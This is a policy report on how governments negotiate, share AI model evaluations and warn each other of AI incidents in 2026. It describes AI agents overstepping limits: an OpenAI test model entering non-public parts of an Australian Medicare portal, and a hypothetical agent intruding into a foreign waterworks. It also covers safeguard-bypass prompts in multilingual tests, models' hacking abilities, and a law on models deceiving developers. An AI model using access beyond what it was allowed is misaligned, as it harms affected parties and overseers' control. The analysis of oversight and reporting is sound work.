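The EU's procedure is slower and better documented. When the Council authorises the Commission to negotiate, it can attach directives and appoint a committee of national officials for the Commission to consult during the talks. The Council issued its mandate for the Council of Europe's AI convention in November 2022. The Commission worked out the detailed position with the member states and presented it in the talks, and the negotiators finished the text in March 2024. The Commission also drafts the EU's AI law, so it has plenty of expertise. The European Parliament has a right to information throughout and often votes at the end. But voters who dislike the result will struggle to tell whether the Commission, the Parliament or one of the 27 national governments is responsible.

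In China, the foreign ministry normally speaks for the government, and other bodies supply much of the content. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, including chatbots. The industry ministry deals with manufacturers and technical standards. The science ministry funds research, and one of its vice-ministers led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley. If these bodies disagree, the party can settle the dispute in private.

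Outsiders got a rare look at the participants in May 2024, when China and the United States held talks on AI in Geneva. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official, led a Chinese delegation that included all three of these bodies, as well as the state planning agency and the party's foreign affairs office. One official each from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

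The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of Chinese research institutions that presents itself abroad as the counterpart of other countries' safety institutes. Its scientists can discuss testing methods with foreigners, but their membership doesn't authorise them to speak for the state. When a foreign institute hears a new idea from the association, it learns what some well-placed Chinese experts think, which may or may not become the official position.

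Chinese officials keep closely to the agreed wording. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI well and keep it under human control, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors almost exactly the same thing, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang had also briefed reporters on the September visit, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A foreign government can therefore recognise the Chinese line easily, but it can't tell who wrote it or whether the ministries that would have to carry it out were consulted. China can move quickly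 once its leaders have decided, but neither the legislature nor the press can make them explain the decision.

### The United States in autumn 2026

US officials began using the term "super intelligence" before a formal order required it. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". Kratsios, his science adviser, used "super intelligence" at the UN Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House used the term in its account of the summit with Xi on 25 September. Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September, directing the rest of the executive branch to use the term too.

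A presidential order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes keep the old term, and agencies don't have to change earlier regulations, contracts, grants or presidential actions. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, can therefore keep its title, and the 2024 memorandum with Britain can keep its wording.

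The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order contains no penalty for officials who forget to use the new term. Trump was harsher on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considered people "THE ENEMY" if they still used the old one.

For now, SI has the same definition as artificial intelligence in federal law: a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. This covers spam filters as well as the most powerful new models, so the definition is much broader than the name suggests. The order gave Kratsios until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute, but under section 3 of the order, a later presidential action can replace the one that the executive branch uses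 for SI. A president could therefore change what American officials mean by an "SI incident" without asking Congress or China.

The order also creates a problem for diplomats who draft texts with other countries. It directs the executive branch not to acknowledge the term "artificial intelligence" in "any applicable setting" but doesn't define which settings are applicable, so an American delegate may not know whether she can sign a joint statement that uses the term. The obvious solution is to add a sentence to the statement explaining that the old and new terms mean the same thing. Technical work may be more awkward, because the new federal vocabulary could diverge from the vocabulary in international industry standards. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* raised this risk.

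On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press article published by Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

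The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how agencies learn of breaches and other AI incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That review could help American officials warn other countries about incidents they might otherwise not hear about themselves.

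The four leaders have worked mainly in law, business and investment, judging by the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. None comes from the State Department, the Treasury or the Commerce Department. Trump's post listing the groups the Force would deal with, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), includes consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, but not foreign governments. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) also describes Clayton's new role as domestic.

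Reports differ on whether Bessent belongs to the Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance would be members, but neither appears in the Associated Press's list. If Bessent isn't a member, the official who negotiates with China on AI is outside the group that coordinates AI policy at home.

The Trump administration divided the lead role. Clayton coordinates at home, Bessent negotiates with China, Kratsios speaks at the UN and works on the definition, and the Commerce Department is formally in charge of CAISSI. An earlier order, published in the Federal Register (2025), had already given a different trio joint charge of the government's AI plan: the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Only Trump clearly outranks them all, and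 although he can settle their disputes, he can't read every draft.

In the arrangement's favour, Clayton has direct access to the president and may be able to settle quarrels that the Commerce Department and the White House cyber office could not settle between themselves. The Force was also only weeks old in November. But the dialogue with China was due to meet that month, more than two months before the Force's report, so American negotiators had to start without the report.

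### Two accounts of the same summits

The White House published its fact sheet on the September summit late on 25 September. China's list, dated the next day, is on the foreign ministry's website as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the main points. The American points come from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026), and the Chinese points come from Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

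| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A "round" in November |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
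| Terminology | Both countries agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Relationship | "Strategic stability", based on respect, fairness and reciprocity | The same |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| International waterways | No country or institution may impose tolls | No country or institution shall charge transit fees |
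| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of goods each way | A $30 billion reciprocal reduction |
| Coal | China will import at least 10 million metric tons in both 2027 and 2028 | No mention |
| Arms control | Trump called for talks that include Russia | No mention |

On most subjects, the two governments described the same agreement. They had evidently settled some of the wording together, since "respect, fairness and reciprocity" appears in both accounts in the same order. Their sentences about the dialogue and the channel also match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. "Exchange" and "round" differ slightly: The Korea Times took the American "exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in November, whereas a "round" of a dialogue sounds more like a meeting of officials.

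The only plain disagreement about AI is over whether China accepted the term "superintelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, which politely avoids either contradicting Trump or agreeing with him. Wang and Xi both kept saying "artificial intelligence" in October and November, so the American claim was probably wrong, or at least premature.

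Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's remarks at the White House about human control were more cautious. American clearance could not have made Trump's statement reliable, because only China can say what its position is, but his staff could have asked Beijing first.

The two accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, have less in common. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for the countries to "strengthen communication and coordination" on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it didn't mention any new agreement on AI. The market news site BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported Trump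 as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

A third government should therefore not treat the guardrails as a commitment unless both governments confirm them and say what they are. The September channel is better confirmed, because each government announced it in its own words and the descriptions match.

### The case against tight clearance

Sending more texts to more offices for approval can leave a government's position out of date, because clearance takes time and AI changes quickly. The EU Council issued its mandate for the AI convention on 21 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days later. The Commission then negotiated for almost sixteen months under directives that ministers had approved before that release. The Council could in principle have updated them, but only by going back to the member states.

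Clearance also tends to make texts vague, because a ministry can usually remove a sentence that threatens its interests, even when another ministry wants to keep it. After enough rounds, Ruritania's "within 24 hours" becomes "in a timely manner", which every ministry approves because it doesn't require any of them to act. Xi's phrase about human control is easy for Chinese officials to repeat partly because it doesn't specify who must control what. But clearance doesn't explain every vague text. The other government may have insisted on the wording, or both leaders may have wanted an announcement without an obligation.

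Scientific staff face the most serious problem, because clearance can change their findings as well as their wording. NASA's inspector general concluded in 2008 that the agency's press office had played down or misrepresented climate research to the public for more than a year. The researchers had done their work properly, but other officials controlled how it was presented.

International approval can have a similar effect. In Berlin in April 2014, governments reviewed, line by line, a summary of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. They removed graphs that sorted countries' emissions by income group, which remained in the full report. The panel requires its scientists to confirm that the summary is consistent with the full report. This protects the accuracy of what remains but can't ensure that governments keep everything important.

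The evidence from AI is thinner. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, but this may be partly because it has no permanent leader. Executive Order 14434 puts a smaller and more unusual pressure on the wording its staff use. Suppose a tester wants to tell a British colleague that a new model is impressive but nowhere near superintelligence as researchers use the term, a point Tom's Hardware makes about today's best models. In an official report, she might have to write that "this SI system is not superintelligent." Her colleague would probably understand, but a minister who read only the summary might not.

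Governments can reduce these problems by clearing different parts of a message separately. Policy officials can approve the covering letter and decide whether to send the results. Security officials can remove secrets if they mark each removal. Neither group should be able to change a score or rewrite a conclusion. A minister could still withhold an unwelcome result, so the testers need a deadline for the decision and a written reason for any refusal.

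## Sharing model evaluations with other governments

Another government might not receive a safety institute's evaluation result even if policy officials don't change it. Suppose Ruritania's institute finds that a new model can finish 31 of 50 hacking tasks without help. The company that built the model may object to sharing the score with a neighbouring government, an intelligence agency may classify it, or the institute may have permission to send only a summary.

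### From the laboratory to another capital

The neighbour first needs to know who ran the test, because a score that Ruritania's own testers measured is better evidence than one a company reported to them. The testers also know the details needed to interpret the score, such as the number of attempts and whether the model's safeguards were on.

Testers depend on a developer for access to an unreleased model, and their agreement with the developer largely determines what they can do with the results. In May 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government evaluators can test these companies' models before and after release, and that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The published descriptions don't specify who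 owns the results. The Commerce Department took down its web page about the agreements the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

American federal laboratories often work with companies under a standard contract called a cooperative research and development agreement. The law behind these contracts forbids a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets the company has supplied, and lets it withhold some commercially sensitive results for up to five years. An institute working under such a contract might therefore have no right to send all of its own report abroad. In 2025 the testing company Scale AI offered developers even more control. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes an arrangement in which developers could have a model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with the American institute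 or its foreign counterparts. Ruritania could avoid some disputes over sharing by listing in each agreement the governments that may receive results, and giving the company a short deadline to object.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI, for example, downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and tested it on servers CAISI controlled. This is one reason governments publish so much about Chinese models, many of which are open-weight.

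Even if the developer agrees to release a result, the government may classify it, for instance because it reveals an unfixed flaw or because the test tasks came from intelligence work. The agency that classified the result then normally decides which foreign governments can see it. The recipient needs cleared staff and usually an agreement on protecting secrets, so a small safety institute may have to rely on its own country's intelligence service to read the result and pass on a version the institute can use.

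Ruritania can also choose how much to send. The full data would let the neighbour check the scoring, but a careless reader might learn from it how to carry out the attacks. A summary is safer but harder to check. If Ruritania sends only its method, the neighbour can run the test itself, provided it can get the model. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's safety institute has argued for being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding hazardous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

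Scale and CAISSI partnered on DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Scale kept the test data private so that developers couldn't train models on it. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but another government can't check the questions without Scale's help.

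Finally, the neighbour should ask whose view it is reading. "The model finished thirty-one tasks" is the institute's finding, while "The model is too dangerous to sell" is a policy judgement that becomes Ruritania's official position only if the government adopts it.

### Who tests what in the United States

The White House order of 2 June 2026 put the most sensitive American tests outside the Commerce Department. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the design of that process. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

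Under the order, officials will share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention foreign governments. The NSA could still tell close allies what it found, but it would probably do so through its usual partners, such as Britain's GCHQ. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) might then learn of an American result from British intelligence before American testers shared it.

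Developers may also let the US government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) instead describes this as 30 days before general release. The difference matters to foreign institutes that test unreleased models, because they could be among those partners and would then get the model only after the US government. The scheme is voluntary, however, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement, so a company could send a model to London and Washington on the same day without breaking the order.

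CAISSI leads the unclassified evaluations, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Its staff may also know classified results, because agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings alongside experts from other agencies. Suppose a model solves 40% of CAISSI's public hacking tasks, but the NSA finds in a classified test that it can also break into a type of power station. CAISSI could truthfully report the 40% score to Ruritania but be unable to mention the power station. Ruritania should therefore treat an unclassified score as evidence of some of a model's capabilities, without assuming that the model has no others.

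CAISI must represent American interests abroad, both by opposing foreign regulation and by helping ensure American "dominance" of international standards, a word that first appeared in the US Commerce Department's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. A tester can often represent those interests and still report results honestly. For example, she can report that a model completed 31 of 50 tasks and argue the next day that a European rule is too expensive.

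CAISI's two jobs, sharing safety findings with other governments and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, are harder to combine when a test result could lead to regulation. The European Commission belongs to the same international network of testers as CAISI, and it also enforces the EU's AI Act. If CAISI found a dangerous flaw in an American model, sending the evidence to the Commission would be good science and might help prevent harm, but it might also lead the Commission to restrict an American company. Britain's institute has no regulatory powers, so CAISI could share the same result with it at less risk of prompting restrictions.

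The duty could also affect which results the centre publishes, even if every published score is correct. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration blocked CAISI from publishing its assessments. The block was evidently partial or temporary, because CAISI released its assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July and a joint assessment with Britain of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, six days later. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports had largely stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A foreign government that sees American tests of Chinese models but not of American ones can't use those tests to judge which country's models are safer.

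Foreign governments can learn about some flaws in American models from Britain rather than the United States. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI discovered and none from its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI may have found others that the companies didn't publish, but its annual budget is also about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press.

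### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. News reports, and an Anthropic statement quoted by Malay Mail (2026), described the letter as an order to suspend access for foreigners. Legally, it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

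The reports of a suspension were correct, but it was brief. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) described them as "trusted" American firms. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

The letter covered foreign safety institutes, since their staff are mostly foreign persons and the law firm's account mentions no exception for them. The best-documented loss was the EU's. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House, and the EU lost that access within days. Britain seems to have lost less, because its institute had examined the models before their release. It would have had to delay any further testing or get a licence. Chatham House says the American restrictions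 affected foreign institutes, but it doesn't identify any British test they interrupted.

The letter restricted the models themselves and didn't obviously prevent AISI from sharing results it already had. But it treated remote access to a model as an export, which Mayer Brown calls a departure from the department's published advice since 2009. If the department keeps this interpretation, it could stop a foreign institute's tests without involving CAISI. CAISI had tested one of the models days before the shutdown, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

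In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time that had happened with an Anthropic model. Mint reported that, according to the company, only certain American organisations could use the model. Later that month, the White House asked to review new models before AISI did, a request since reversed. Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. The official's statement could still be true if American testers had Astra first, but British officials had reason to wonder when the policy began.

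The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States doesn't settle such disputes. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access directly instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would help only if they covered every American body that can block access. In 2026 those included the Commerce Department's export officials and the national cyber director, none of whom answer to CAISI.

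### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The network's mission statement leaves members free to keep their test results to themselves. It describes a plan to develop common testing practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing domestic results "as appropriate" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

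The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the name change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their names.

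The Network has run joint tests mainly to learn how to test models. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. A second exercise examined whether models that follow safety rules in English also do so in other languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States as taking part: Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, joined by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea.

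In the second exercise, testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model both graded the answers. The effectiveness of the safeguards varied with the language and type of harm, and so did the reliability of the automated grader. A government that tests only in English could therefore approve a model whose safeguards work badly for many of its citizens, and automated scores may not be comparable across languages.

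A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants said they were mainly interested in problems with the tests, not in the models' scores. This made it easier to cooperate, since none of them had to defend or condemn a particular company's product. But ministers could learn little from the exercise about whether a model was safe.

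UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* later listed eight points on which the members agree. For example, testers should say what an evaluation is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members could not agree on how much information to publish when it might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

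The Network completed its first full guidance document around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model and keep proper records. It builds on guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, so in this case CAISI's duty to promote American standards fitted well with the scientific work.

### Comparing two assessments of GLM-5.2

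In July 2026 the British and American institutes separately assessed the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Both compared it with "closed" American models, which users can reach only through the developer's services.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate compares the release dates of models that perform about equally well. GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as well on simulated attacks against whole networks as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

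CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. But it called GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, and put its overall abilities level with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. A newspaper could therefore cite a government institute for a gap of four, six or seven months, or simply for a large one.

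| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks | 70 tasks of its own | Public tests of writing attacks and solving security puzzles |
| Closest match on them | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| Limit on effort | Five attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens each | 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle; 300 messages per attack-writing task |
| Attacks on whole networks | Matched Opus 4.5 | Not tested |
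| Skills beyond hacking | Not tested | Matched GPT-5.2 overall |

(A token is a short piece of text, and CAISI's weighting counts text the model writes more heavily than text it reads.)

Most of these differences come from the tasks. A network attack requires a model to sustain a plan over many steps, so a model can be good at the individual skills and still get stuck. Britain's main simulation has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got to around step 11. UK AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks. Its headline range also makes the other open-weight model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, look better than it is. On the main simulation, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

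UK AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 is "four months behind" the best closed models and CAISI's finding that it is "significantly less capable" can both be true, because closed models improved sharply after Opus 4.6. UK AISI estimated how long ago the best closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, while CAISI measured how far ahead they are now. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, two months before GLM-5.2, scored 57.2% on CAISI's test of writing attacks, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

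CAISI combines results from different tests into one score by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale. If a model's ability is *d* points above a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is 400 points stronger succeeds about 91% of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models even if it didn't run the same tests on all of them. But the ranking depends on which tests are included, so Britain could use the same formula with its own tasks and get a different ranking, even if neither country made a mistake.

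The two institutes would be in real conflict if they ran the same version of the model on the same tasks, with the same limits and scoring, and got results too far apart for chance to explain. The closest case comes from their joint work. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on a test where CAISI alone had given it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the 24% figure has a similar error, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty, so the set-up may have changed slightly. The gap is too small to matter to a minister, since both figures are less than half of Mythos Preview's, but it would matter if a law or agreement set a threshold at 23%.

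Conflicting conclusions would be more serious. If Britain had said that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos Preview and the United States had said it matched Opus 4.6, other governments would not have known how urgently to protect their hospitals. They would have needed the institutes' records of individual attempts to find out who was right.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reduced this risk because both institutes endorsed the same findings a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the test of writing attacks. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access, but noted that their simulation had no defenders.

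The two institutes also called the results preliminary, because the way the model was hosted limited the tests they could run. They published before Moonshot was due to release the model for download, which gave other governments a few days to prepare. A joint text has the same weakness as a joint statement by diplomats, because outsiders can't tell whether either institute wanted to say more.

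## Warning another government of an AI incident

The British and American institutes had about a week to agree on what to say about Kimi K3. A government that has to warn another about an AI agent loose in a hospital's network may have only a few hours, and it will know far less when it starts writing.

### From detection to public statement

Suppose a Ruritanian company is training an agent. On Monday morning, an engineer notices from the agent's records that it has got into the control system of a waterworks in the neighbouring country. The company stops the agent and at noon sends a short report to Ruritania's cyber centre, which companies must legally notify. By three, officials there have decided that the incident is serious because the waterworks supplies a city, although nobody knows yet whether the agent changed anything. A minister approves a warning at four. Ruritania's contact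 point sends it to the neighbour's contact point and telephones to check that somebody has read it. For the rest of the week, technicians in both countries swap details and correct the first message, which gave the wrong time for the intrusion. On Friday, each government publishes a statement after showing the other a draft.

In a real incident, the warning can stall at any of these steps. The company may not check what its agents did, in which case it has nothing to report. If it does check, it may want to finish investigating before it reports anything, partly because its lawyers don't want to admit to something that may not have happened. The authority that gets the report may lack the expertise to judge how serious the incident is, or may not realise that the affected computers are abroad.

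Approval can be the slowest step in sending a warning, because every ministry consulted can ask for another hour. Ruritania can avoid most of this delay by approving warnings in advance. Its ministries agree once on a form and a threshold for sending it. When an incident meets the threshold, a duty officer can fill in the form and send it, even at night, without asking anyone.

A neighbouring government might hear about an AI incident from its own security staff or from the company involved, rather than from the company's home government. A call from the company is often fastest, but the company may not know who handles emergencies in a foreign government, and it can't see whether other companies' agents have done the same thing. Its home government can find out and can usually order the company to keep the evidence, while a foreign government would struggle to do either.

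### Who hears from the company

Governments rarely watch an AI company's servers themselves, so their warnings depend on what the company reports and to whom.

The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

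The act doesn't define undue delay, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines. Once a company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

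Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will matter once the act's delayed rules for those systems take effect. The maker reports an incident to the authority in the member state where it happened, and that authority must tell the Commission immediately.

Information should therefore be shared well within the EU, but the act does much less to ensure that it reaches other countries. Article 78 allows but does not require the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. If a European company's AI agent got into a Ruritanian hospital's computer systems, officials in Brussels could either warn Ruritania or say nothing without breaking the act.

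The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents, but two states have their own requirements. In California, SB 53 has required developers since January 2026 to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as certain incidents that kill or injure people, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government.

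New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers much less time. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Warning a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Allowed but not required |
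| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authority, which tells the Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Allowed but not required |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Not required |

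A Californian official who learned that an AI agent had entered a foreign hospital's computer systems could probably call that country's government directly, since a warning is not an agreement and needs no treaty power. But she would have to find out whom to call, and she would have no instructions to do so. She would more likely tell Washington and assume that someone there would pass the warning on. The State Department might then learn of an American company's accident from California, the company, a newspaper or a complaint by the affected country's ambassador.

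### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing a model internally by asking it to find information about public spending on medicine. The model got into parts of an Australian government website that were not open to the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs payments for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, uses the site to publish Medicare statistics. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, OpenAI said that the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

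The case did little direct harm, but it is the best-documented example so far of an AI incident that crossed a border and of how slowly news of such an incident can travel. The timeline below combines reports by Tom's Hardware and the Guardian with documents that the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays the Guardian's reporting, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers the documents.

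| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after access | Days after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 | |
| 12 August | OpenAI has logged the incident by this date | 55 | 0 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 84 | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 89 | 34 |
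| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 93 | 38 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 | 41 |
| 24 September | The breach is public by this date | 98 | 43 |
| 6 October | Parliamentary hearing | 110 | 55 |

(In Australian time the agent got in on 19 June, which would take a day off the first count.)

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days counts from the intrusion. Counted from discovery, the delay was about 29 days. OpenAI has said only that it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing its earlier tests after the July attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the roughly 55 days before discovery, which were a failure of monitoring, because the failure to report began only once OpenAI knew of the activity.

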